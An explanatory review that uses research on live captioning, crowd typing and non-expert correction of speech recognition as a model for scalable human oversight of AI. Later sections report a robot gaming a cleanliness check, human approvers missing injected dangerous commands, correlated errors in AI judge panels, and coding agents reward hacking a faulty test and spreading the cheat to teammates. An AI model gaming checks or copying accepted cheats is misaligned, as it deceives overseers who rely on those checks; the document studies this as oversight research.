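# Real-time correction of machine output by non-experts as a model for human oversight of AI

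## Live captions, their errors, and human supervision of AI

Live captions display speech as text on a screen within seconds. Deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people use them to follow lectures, meetings, medical appointments and broadcasts. Professionals with years of training produce the most reliable captions. Software alone is cheaper but makes more mistakes. Researchers have also tried having people with no captioning training type what they can catch, or correct the software's text as it scrolls past. Their situation seems much like that of people who supervise AI systems today, who have too much output to check, too little time and often too little expertise, though how far the similarity holds depends on the details of both jobs.

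### Three ways to caption live speech

The World Health Organization estimates that 430 million people need rehabilitation for disabling hearing loss, and expects the number to pass 700 million by 2050. Not all of them want captions. *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions* (Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham, 2013) notes that the people who usually prefer captions are those who lost their hearing as adults or do not know sign language. Some people also choose captions over an interpreter for technical subjects, because captions keep the speaker's own terms. *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts* (Lasecki, Miller and colleagues, 2012) reports that captions have to arrive within about five seconds for readers to take part in a conversation or a class.

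Live captioning is difficult because people talk faster than they type. Kushalnagar and colleagues found an average speaking rate of about 170 words a minute in 240 captioned YouTube lectures. A proficient touch typist manages around 75. In communication access real-time translation (CART), professional stenographers use a keyboard on which they press several keys at once to enter a group of sounds, and software expands each of these chords into words. A sentence that takes 63 key presses on an ordinary keyboard takes 12 chords. Other CART captioners "respeak", which means they repeat what they hear into speech recognition software trained on their voice while they keep listening. Both skills take a long time to learn. Stenographers train for two to three years, and certification in the United States requires 225 words a minute at 98% accuracy.

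That training makes CART expensive. Lasecki and colleagues put the price at $120 to $200 an hour in 2012, and captioners had to be booked in advance for at least an hour. Public price lists show similar figures. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts lists $108 to $147 an hour for standard jobs and $190 to $240 for long jobs that one captioner handles alone. The Viscardi Center's *Cost Data*, a Minnesota price list, lists remote CART at $136 an hour and on-site CART at a minimum of $526.50, because on-site bookings are for at least three hours. These prices make CART impractical for a student who wants captions for a ten-minute chat after class, even if a captioner is free.

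Often no human captioner is available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* counts 17,700 jobs in the United States in 2024 for both occupations together. It projects no growth by 2034, though it expects an ageing population to raise demand for CART. *On-site CART Captioning Tech* (2026), a National Court Reporters Association notice for a July 2026 training session, describes captioners turning down or passing on requests at least once a week. The association has an interest in the matter, and also backs a bill that would require human-made captions for official federal communications (Brehm, 2026, *From the ADA to the CART Act*). Still, the official projection gives no reason to expect many more captioners.

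Professional captions contain errors too. Stenographers rarely know the subject of a specialist lecture, and their accuracy drops in noise. *CARTGPT* (2024), a work in progress, used a language model to merge CART captions of noisy speech with automatic captions. The merged captions were 5.6% more accurate than the CART captions alone.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, costs little and is available at any moment. In 2012 it was hardly usable for live captions. Accuracy fell below 50% when the software had no training on the speaker's voice, when several people spoke, or when the microphone was poor or far away. ASR has improved greatly since then, but *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) lists noise, specialised vocabulary, accents and less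 widely resourced languages as conditions that still degrade it. Deaf and hard-of-hearing readers also continue to report serious problems with automatic captions. Caption errors can affect how viewers judge the speaker, too. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) found that error-prone subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content of a talk compared with accurate ones, whatever the speaker's accent.

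The remaining option is to use people who can hear and type but have no other qualification. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) mentions two versions of this. In one, a crowd types the speech from scratch, as in the Scribe system of Lasecki and colleagues, which merges fragments from several typists. In the other, non-experts inspect ASR output and fix it, as groups of three did in the study by Kuhn and colleagues in Stuttgart. A person who edits machine output this way is a corrector. Students would do such work for $8 to $12 an hour at 2012 rates, so several students cost less than one stenographer. The better ASR gets, the more sense it makes to correct its output rather than type from scratch. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* anticipates this shift and the possibility that software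 will replace the human altogether.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, one lines up the caption with an exact transcript of the speech so that as few changes as possible turn one into the other, and then counts the changes:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the speaker said. Because insertions count as errors, a bad enough caption can score above 100%.

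Lasecki and colleagues give an example from a lecture. The speaker said "we have a crystal that has a two-fold axis", and the ASR software turned "two-fold axis" into "twenty four lexus". Suppose the rest came out right. If "two fold" counts as two words, the speaker said ten words and the software substituted three, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. (If the hyphen makes "two-fold" a single word, there are nine words, two substitutions and one insertion, and the WER rises to 33%. Such conventions are why researchers standardise spelling and punctuation before they score anything.)

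A hurried typist who dropped "we", "that" and the second "a" would also produce a WER of 30%, but that caption would be easier to understand. Readers can fill in a missing "we" without noticing, but they couldn't work out that "twenty four lexus" refers to the symmetry of a crystal.

| Caption | Errors | WER | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we have a crystal that has a twenty four lexus | 3 substitutions | 30% | 7 of 10 words | 7 of 10 words |
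| have a crystal has two fold axis | 3 deletions | 30% | 7 of 10 words | 7 of 7 words |

The last two columns hold measures that Lasecki and colleagues added for live captions. Coverage is the share of spoken words that appear in the caption no earlier than the speaker said them and no more than ten seconds later. Precision is the share of words in the caption that match the speech within the same ten seconds. If every word in the example arrives in time, the two captions have the same coverage but different precision. A correct word that arrives after eleven seconds lowers coverage just as a missing word does.

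Latency is the time between a spoken word and its appearance on the screen. Lasecki and colleagues average it over all the words that match. This average excludes words that never appear, so a system that skips hard words can look fast, and latency is of little use without a measure of coverage.

None of these measures accounts for which words matter. Lasecki and colleagues observed that ASR tends to substitute words that sound similar but mean something else, while people tend to substitute words that mean the same, such as "anyone" for "anybody". WER penalises both equally. Kuhn and colleagues review criticism of WER on these grounds but still use it alongside ratings by DHH readers, because it is the standard in speech research. The weakness matters more outside captioning, where one wrong output in a thousand may be as minor as a misplaced comma or as serious as a deleted database.

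### Scalable oversight

In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems when people have too little time or skill to judge every output directly. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its training would reward what a user would think of the result after inspecting it closely for a few hours. No one has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug then scores well, even though the office isn't clean. One of the paper's proposals is to give the system the judgement from close inspection on only a small fraction of occasions, such as a random 10%, and have it learn to predict that judgement on the rest.

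The same paper also discusses asking a human to approve risky actions before the system takes them. Amodei and colleagues argue that this runs into the oversight problem again, because there may be too many actions for people to check, or they may come too fast for people to judge.

Later work moved the emphasis from time to skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Its experiments used tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the model fail. Participants who discussed the task with an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers both the possibility that an agent acts faster than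 a person can review and the possibility that it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

The volume of AI output may become a problem before its difficulty does. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that this quantity threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output.

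A human reviewer, unlike a corrector, judges or approves output without editing it, and in practice the work is often quite simple. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its traditional mode, it shows the user a prompt before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

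That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. But the decline over a session looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and there is no obvious reason it would occur only in experiments. Users do object more often when there is something to think about. They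 reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The comparison

Live correction and AI oversight share four features. A machine produces output quickly and makes mistakes. The people who check it are less skilled than the professionals they stand in for. They have little time. Somebody else depends on the result, usually without the means to verify it. One DHH participant in the Stuttgart focus groups said that "a human being should still stand between AI and us", which is much the same arrangement that many people want for AI in general.

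No published work appears to compare live caption correction with human oversight of AI. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that their way of combining partial work from many people could extend to other tasks, but they mean tasks that people perform, not the supervision of AI. The closest work is *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), in which people critique and polish machine-written descriptions of videos, a process the paper calls oversight. Each video took them about 15 minutes, as long as writing a description from scratch, but the descriptions were about 3.7 times longer. However, these people were professional video creators and did not have to keep up with a live speaker. The comparison is therefore an inference from separate research on captioning and on AI oversight.

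Caption correction fits the 2016 version of the problem much better than the 2022 version. A corrector understands the speech, usually better than the software does, and lacks only the speed to write it all down. Captioning is therefore a poor model for supervising a system that has more knowledge than its supervisor, but a more promising one for the shortage of time that Bodkin and colleagues describe.

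The most basic question is then whether the accuracy gain transfers to AI oversight. Untrained correctors do lower a transcript's error rate, but they can check the text against the speaker's voice. A person looking at an unfamiliar shell command has no comparable standard, and Anthropic's experiment suggests how much that could matter.

It is just as uncertain whether the acceptability threshold, the highest error level that users still rate as good enough, transfers. Caption readers can tolerate some errors because they fill gaps from context. Amodei and colleagues used speech systems as an example of AI with relatively limited potential for harm, in contrast to systems that control things directly and can do damage that people cannot correct afterwards. A threshold based on captions may be far too lenient for systems of the second kind.

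Caption correctors see the whole caption stream, but organisations that deploy AI agents increasingly have to choose what share of the outputs a person reviews. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer audit questions from patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The organisation either accepts a finished audit automatically or sends it to a clinician. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second of 29.6%.

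## Merging what several typists catch into one caption stream

Lasecki and colleagues' Scribe system (Legion:Scribe) depends on typists missing different words. No typist can keep up with a lecturer alone, but software can try to combine the parts they each catch.

### From sound to text

A reader presses a button on a phone or laptop, and a server streams the audio to several typists at once, who listen on a web page and type as much as they can. They would tend to type the same words, because some parts of a sentence stand out more than others, so Scribe varies the volume. Each typist hears a repeating cycle of four seconds of loud audio and six seconds of quieter audio, and earns more for words from the loud part. The cycles are staggered, so with ten typists set one second apart, four hear loud audio at any moment in the lecture.

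On an electrical engineering lecture, people typed 54.7% of the words in the periods played louder to them and 23.3% of the rest. On chemistry lectures, they typed 50.4% and 15.4%. An earlier design, which cut the audio into separate clips and divided them among the typists, worked less well. People needed time to adjust to each clip, and they favoured quality over speed.

After typing a word and a space, a typist has 800 milliseconds to fix the word before it locks. The server then looks for the same word in what the others have typed recently. If it finds a match, it merges the two into a single node in a graph of linked words. The spellings can differ, because the software counts the letter changes between two words and treats a slip to a neighbouring key as a smaller difference than a slip across the keyboard.

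Each link has a weight that estimates how likely one word is to follow the other, based on what the typists entered and on Google's counts of two- and three-word sequences in English. The server writes the caption by following the heaviest link from each word to the next. The search is greedy, so it never goes back to check whether a weaker link would have led to a better sentence. Finally, the server restores words that had strong support but were not on the path.

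### A merge by hand

Take the sentence about the crystal again, with "two fold" as two words, and suppose that four people type parts of it:

| Spoken | we | have | a | crystal | that | has | a | two | fold | axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typist 1 | we | have | a | crystal | | | | | | |
| Typist 2 | | have | a | crystal | that | has | | | | |
| Typist 3 | | | | | | has | a | two | fold | axis |
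| Typist 4 | | | | | | | a | two | full | axis |
| Support | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 each | 2 |

Most of this merge is easy. Typists 1 and 2 overlap on "have a crystal" and typists 2 and 3 overlap on "has", so the server can follow the words from one end of the sentence to the other. The second "a" needs some care because, when typist 3 enters it, the most recent "a" on the server is the one before "crystal". Joining the two would make the sentence run backwards from "has" to an earlier word, so the server creates a new node for the second "a".

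After "two", one person typed "fold" and another typed "full", so the choice depends on the word counts. It may well be wrong, since "two full" is common in everyday English and "two fold" is mostly technical. Lasecki and colleagues hoped to use counts from the lecture's subject for such cases. If "full" is chosen, nine of the ten words are right, and coverage and precision are both 90%.

If the server requires at least two people to type a word before it appears, "full" disappears, but so do "fold", "we" and "that". The caption becomes "have a crystal has a two axis", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 70%. Scribe gives the reader a slider, running from "Most Accurate" to "Most Complete", that changes how many typists have to agree.

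### What the typists achieved

Lasecki and colleagues tested the system on four five-minute clips of MIT engineering and chemistry lectures, with 20 local participants, who typed 77 words a minute on average. They bought professional transcripts to score the captions against, but first had to correct errors in the transcripts.

| | Coverage | Precision | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typist | 29.0% | 87.4% | 60.9% |
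| ASR | 32.3% | 48% | 63.4% |
| Scribe, balanced setting | 66% | 80.3% | 45.1% |
| CART | 88.5% | 94.7% | 10.9% |

(Some of the WERs look too low for the coverage beside them. The likely reason is that WER has no ten-second limit, so late words still count.)

The figure people usually quote from this study, 93.2%, is not in the table. The abstract gives it as the share of speech that ten workers accurately cover, and *Adaptive Time Windows for Real-Time Crowd Captioning* (Murphy, Lasecki and colleagues, 2013) repeats it in much the same words. It is actually the share of words that at least one of the ten people typed in time, which is the most a perfect merger could have recovered from their input. The live merger reached 74%, losing about a fifth of what the typists had caught and falling well short of CART. The project page of ROC HCI, the Rochester laboratory behind Scribe, likewise says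 that seven typists captured around 90% of the words, as much as a professional, but that figure also measures what they typed rather than the merged captions a reader sees.

Even the 93.2% is a little lower than chance would suggest. If each person caught a random 29% of the words, ten people would together catch 1 − 0.71¹⁰, or about 97%. But everyone missed some of the same words. Nobody typed "non-aqueous," for example, when a chemistry lecturer said it. Lasecki and colleagues blame the pay scheme, which did not reward long or complicated words enough. Adding typists does not help much with such words, which are probably the ones a student most needs in a chemistry lecture.

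Merging also did not improve precision. A single typist's words were correct more often than those in the merged caption, which sometimes repeated words. But Scribe caught more than twice as much as one typist. It was also faster than CART, with an average latency of 2.89 seconds against 4.38, though both met the five-second target. Its lead over automatic speech recognition dates from 2012, when the software was much worse than it is now. The study left tests with deaf and hard-of-hearing readers for later.

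The team also recruited 18 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Together they covered 78.0% of the words, and three workers together covered 59.7% on average. These figures also appear to describe the typing before it was merged. Captioning 20 minutes of speech cost $13.84 in total.

### Slower sound and a better merger

*Scribe* (2017), the team's later article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes TimeWarp, which helps typists by slowing the audio without letting them fall behind. A typist's own segment, 3.25 seconds of speech, plays at half speed and takes 6.5 seconds. The next 9.75 seconds of speech play at one and a half times normal speed, which also takes 6.5 seconds. After 13 seconds the typist has caught up with the speaker and the cycle starts again. Four groups of typists take turns, so that someone is responsible for every segment.

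In a test with 24 volunteers, mostly students, TimeWarp cut average latency from 4.34 to 3.36 seconds because the slower audio let people type along instead of holding words in memory. The volunteers' coverage and precision did not change detectably. Workers on Mechanical Turk had more room to improve, and TimeWarp raised their coverage by 11% and their precision by 13% in relative terms.

Murphy and colleagues instead adjusted the length of each person's segment to how well that person was typing. Coverage per worker rose from 14.8% to 22.8% of the speech, and the task called for at most about 25%. However, their software scored the typing against the true transcript, which nobody has during a live lecture. They expected that agreement with the other typists could replace it.

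The 2017 article also reports a more accurate merging method from *Text Alignment for Real-Time Crowd Captioning* (Naim, Gildea and colleagues, 2013). The original graph grows word by word and cannot undo a bad match. The newer method takes about 15 seconds of typing from everyone, searches for the best way to line up all the captions together, and takes a majority vote at each position, dropping words with only one vote. In one example, six people typed parts of a sentence about the "operational aspects" of a class, and nobody typed the whole merged sentence. Only one person typed both "operational" and "aspects", but each word had at least two votes, so both were kept.

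This method reached an accuracy of 57.4%, measured as 1 − WER, against 42.6% for the graph merger on the same four clips. The size of that gain is doubtful, because the graph merger's WER was reported as 45.1% in 2012, an accuracy of 54.9%. Against that figure, the gain is 2.5 percentage points rather than 14.8. Neither later paper explains why the graph merger did so much worse as a baseline. The new method has to align at least seven to ten seconds of typing to do well, so it shows a provisional caption first and finalizes it later. *Sliding Alignment Windows for Real-Time Crowd Captioning* (Kazemi, Lavaee and colleagues, 2014) replaced the method's fixed blocks of time with a sliding window.

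Naim and colleagues found little benefit from using more than seven typists. A statistical model of English hardly helped either, lowering the word error rate by 0.21%. They suggest that the software only has to put words in order, not recognise them. It gets nearly all its information about the speech from the typists.

### Filtering out bad input

That makes careless or confused typists a problem. In *Online Quality Control for Real-Time Crowd Captioning*, Lasecki and Bigham (2012) had 42 Mechanical Turk workers caption the same 20 minutes of lectures, and about a quarter of them produced clearly bad input. Most of these workers had misunderstood the instructions or could not hear the sound, and hardly any seemed malicious. One typed 65 words of complaint about hearing nothing. When the interface beeped to announce a bonus period, another typed "beep" and a third typed "tring".

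The remedy was to have the filter pass only words that at least two people had typed within ten seconds of each other, which raised precision from 57.9% to 81.2%. Lasecki and Bigham describe coverage as nearly unchanged in their abstract, but write in their discussion that this rule reduces coverage and adds delay, since a word has to wait for a second person to type it.

They also tried scoring typists instead of words. Ignoring typists who matched the others on less than 10% of their words raised precision from 82.9% to 93.2% in one comparison, with no loss of coverage. Much stricter thresholds lowered precision because they also excluded good typists, which gave more weight to the bad input that remained. The typists' quality hardly changed over the session, so a longer-running system could probably learn which ones to trust.

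### When agreement is evidence

The filter works because two people are unlikely to type the same word unless the speaker said it. It could fail when the same sound misleads both of them, as the beeps did. The filter rejected the beeps only because the two workers spelled them differently. If both had written "beep" within ten seconds of each other, the filter would have accepted it as speech.

The same problem arises when several people review the output of an AI system, though the captioning studies do not make this connection. Suppose three reviewers each approve or reject an output, the majority decides, and each reviewer is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

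3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Three mediocre reviewers make one good one, with an error rate of 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each person's errors have a common cause, such as a persuasive but false explanation in the output itself. On 5% of items all three are wrong together. On the other 95% they err independently at a rate of 5.3%, which leaves each individual's total at 10%. The majority's error rate is then:

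0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

More reviewers of the same kind could bring this down towards 5%, but never below it. A unanimous verdict loses even more of its value:

| Errors | Majority is wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.14% |
| Half shared | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

Nothing in the votes themselves reveals which row applies. An organisation can find out only by comparing some verdicts with a trustworthy answer.

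Agreement between two typists is stronger evidence than agreement between two reviewers answering a yes-or-no question, even when the reviewers work separately. A typist who mishears a word could write any of thousands of wrong words, so two typists who both err will seldom write the same one. Two reviewers who both err always agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

Combining different kinds of reviewers might help. Lasecki and colleagues expected a match between a typist and ASR to be more reliable than a match between two typists, since people make similar mistakes and the software makes different ones. They did not test this directly, but they found that adding ASR to a single typist raised the possible coverage from 28.5% to 55.3%.

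### Panels of AI models

Reviewers are expensive, so it is tempting to replace them with several AI models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To express the overlap in the models' errors, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

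effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. In the half-shared example above, φ is about 0.47 and the three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

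Panels of people did better on the same material, at an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. A few of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentence pairs, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes. Using models from different companies made little difference, and the three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different companies.

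Other tests also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Like Scribe's 93.2%, that 98.4% measures how often the right answer was available, and the vote did not always select it.

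Several of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, are old by now, and newer models might have less similar errors. Better models alone still seem unlikely to solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

### Agents that see each other's work

Workers can also come to share errors while they work. Scribe's typists could not copy one another, because the interface showed them only whether their own words had matched. Teams of AI agents, however, often read and build on each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent reward hacks, meaning that it passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions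 forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test, and allowed them to stop and report the fault.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had passed. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings.

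Not all agents behave this way. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The networks used a single OpenAI model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Still, a supervisor who saw nearly a third of a team reach the same kind of solution could easily take that as confirmation, even though many of those agents had got it from a neighbour.

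Catching a cheat did not undo its effect on other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so AIs with a common origin do not always share blind spots. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent warned the team in chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, while 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted.

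Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, but does not settle whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Scribe suggests a simpler precaution for human reviewers, which is to have them record their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Nobody has tested this precaution in this setting.

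## Correcting an automatic transcript while the speaker talks

Scribe's typists start with an empty text box, while correctors start with the ASR transcript and change only the mistakes. In theory, this saves a lot of work. If the speaker talks at 150 words a minute, someone who types everything has to enter all of them, while someone who corrects a transcript with a WER of 10% has about 15 errors a minute to fix.

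But fixing an error takes much longer than typing a word. If the caption reads "twenty four lexus" again, the corrector has to hear "two-fold axis", notice that the text differs, move the cursor, select three words, type the right ones and then find the current line. If this takes six seconds, the lecturer has said another 15 words. The corrector hasn't checked any of them, and one or two are probably transcribed wrong too.

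### Earlier editing tools

*Enhancing the Usability of Real-Time Speech Recognition Captioning through Personalised Displays* (Wald and Bain, 2007) describes RealTimeEdit, a tool for correcting speech recognition captions while the speaker talks. One person can find and fix the errors alone, or two can share the job, one with the mouse and the other with the keyboard. A second editor can also fix errors that the first had no time for. Readers can watch the raw captions immediately or the edited ones after a delay.

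Untrained users of a prototype made up to 11 corrections a minute, and a theoretical analysis suggested that trained touch typists could exceed 15. Neither rate is enough to correct every error when a speaker talks at 150 words a minute and the error rate is 22%, which produces 33 errors a minute. Wald and Bain hoped that editors would not need to correct them all. From an analysis of one transcript, they estimated that readers might understand everything if editors fixed only a fifth of the errors, or about 7 a minute. An untrained editor could make that many corrections, but only if they knew which errors to fix while the speaker kept talking. Trials in real settings were still under way at the time.

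*Crowd Caption Correction (CCC)* (Harrington and Vanderheiden, 2013) describes a system that lets people in a meeting correct its captions. In the paper's example, the caption read "notice" when the speaker had said "known as". Anyone with permission can click on a wrong word, type the right one and press Enter, and everyone then sees the correction highlighted. The software prevents two people's edits from conflicting. Participants know the names and technical terms that an outside captioner often gets wrong, but correcting captions can distract them from taking part in the meeting.

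At IBM Research in Tokyo, Takagi, Itoh and Shinkawa tried real-time correction in four real meetings (*Evaluation of Real-time Captioning by Machine Recognition with Human Support*, 2015). The meetings were in Japanese, which people speak at 400 to 600 characters a minute but usually type at 100 to 200. The software split the speech into segments and distributed the automatic transcripts among three to eight non-expert captioners, who listened to the audio and corrected the text. The speech recognition error rate ranged from 29.3% to 42.8%, depending largely on the microphones.

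The captions took 22.8 to 58.8 seconds to appear on average, and human correction accounted for at least 85% of that time. Scribe's merged typing appeared in under three seconds. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants still valued the full wording, since the summaries that note-takers write for them capture only about 20% of a conversation. But they disliked the display because corrections kept appearing on several lines at once. Takagi and colleagues estimated that two skilled captioners or four less skilled ones could keep up with a meeting.

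### Typing only the right word

Gaur, Metze and Bigham (2016) argue in *Manipulating Word Lattices to Incorporate Human Corrections* that editing with a cursor may work for a recording but fails live when people cannot keep up. Gaur, Metze and colleagues (2015) had tried to do without the cursor in *Using Keyword Spotting to Help Humans Correct Captioning Faster*. A worker who sees "lexus" where the speaker said "axis" types "axis" and presses return, and the software finds where the word belongs.

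It can do this because ASR software generates several candidate words for each stretch of sound and stores them in a network called a lattice. The caption shows only the best path through the lattice. When the worker enters "axis", a program searches the lattice for recent moments when the speaker could have said it and gives each one a confidence score for how likely the match is. A second program then adds "axis" to the caption at the most likely moment, unless it is already there.

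Gaur and colleagues first simulated a perfect worker, who entered the right word for every substitution and deletion error within a second. This cut the word error rate from 19.2% to 9.6%. Half of the errors remained because the method cannot remove extra words, places short words imprecisely and sometimes finds no match.

Then they hired Mechanical Turk workers at $6 an hour. Each worker corrected the transcript of one of 11 TED talks without a break, and the talks averaged about 15 minutes. The WER fell only to 16.6%. A worker entered a word every 6.7 seconds, but at a speaking rate of 141 words a minute, the software made an error every 2.2 seconds. Of the words the workers entered, 21.4% were ones the software had already got right, and 3.9% were misspelled. The workers made 29.5% of the valid corrections that a perfect worker would have made.

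The unnecessary entries seem to have wasted time rather than made the captions worse. In the simulation, the WER fell roughly in proportion to the number of corrections, so making 29.5% of them should have lowered it by about 2.8 percentage points. The workers lowered it by 2.6. Their speed limited how much they could correct. Most told Gaur and colleagues that they found it difficult to read, listen and type simultaneously, and some of the difficulty came after each entry, when they had to catch up with the audio and the captions. Removing the cursor had not solved this problem, and early experiments with several workers showed no significant benefit.

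A correction could be more useful if it also applied to the rest of the lecture. Gaur and colleagues picked out the ten most characteristic words from each of 23 computer science lectures. Of these words, 43%, including "semaphore" and "RSS", were missing from a standard speech recognition vocabulary, and many of the missing words came up repeatedly. They proposed that after a worker had entered such a word once, the software should detect later uses of it and correct them automatically.

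*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) applies a related idea to the speech of deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) people, which speech recognisers often transcribe badly. A hearing partner corrects the captions while the DHH person speaks, or flags a word as doubtful without supplying the right one. A language model then writes short sentences containing the corrected words, the speaker records them, and the system retrains the speech recogniser on the recordings.

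Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers each read five scripts of about 600 words, and the software was retrained between scripts. The word error rate fell by a median of 27.2% from the first script to the last, and the speakers recorded only about five minutes of extra audio on average. After training on an hour of corrections, the software also produced more accurate captions than the ones partners had corrected by hand in the first round. These results come from a small recogniser with plenty of room to improve, and from people reading scripts instead of having a conversation.

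### The Stuttgart experiment

A group at Stuttgart Media University ran the most detailed test of live correction by non-professionals, after two smaller studies. In *Evaluating Collaborative Editing of AI-Generated Live Subtitles by Non-Professionals*, Piskorek, Sienel and colleagues (2022) had small teams edit the automatic subtitles of a recorded lecture as if it were live. The editing lowered the word error rate (WER), and it worked better when the subtitles appeared in time with the sound than when they lagged behind. In *Accuracy of AI-generated Captions With Collaborative Manual Corrections in Real-Time* (2023), 40 people tested a prototype for correcting captions together. Accuracy improved on several measures, and the group later reported a reduction in errors of around 30%.

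For the 2025 study, Kuhn and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them undergraduates in computer science. All could hear and were native speakers of German. Sixty worked as editors in 20 groups of three, and the other 15 formed a control group that watched the same video without captions or editing.

The video was an animated explanation of a scientific topic, 10 minutes and 14 seconds long, with 1,381 spoken words. A professional speaker read the text clearly at 135 words a minute over soft background music. Kuhn and colleagues had ten automatic speech recognition services transcribe it and chose a transcript of about average quality, with a word error rate of 9.3%. During the experiment, a server inserted this prepared transcript into a shared document one word at a time, in time with the audio. Each editor's changes appeared in a different colour. The editors could not pause the video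 or talk to each other, and were told to fix wrong words and ignore punctuation and capital letters.

Five groups worked in each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the three editors shared the work | Average WER afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | All three corrected whatever they liked | 6.2% |
| Delayed | They heard the sound 0, 10 and 20 seconds late | 6.5% |
| Chunked | They took turns with short pieces of the text | 6.3% |
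| Mixed | Two took turns, and the third proofread with the sound 10 seconds late | 5.8% |

All 20 groups improved the transcript, and the average WER fell by a third, to 6.2%. The differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant, but with only five groups in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Most editors who worked in parallel reported getting in each other's way. Editors preferred taking turns because it reduced these conflicts and gave them more time with their own piece of text.

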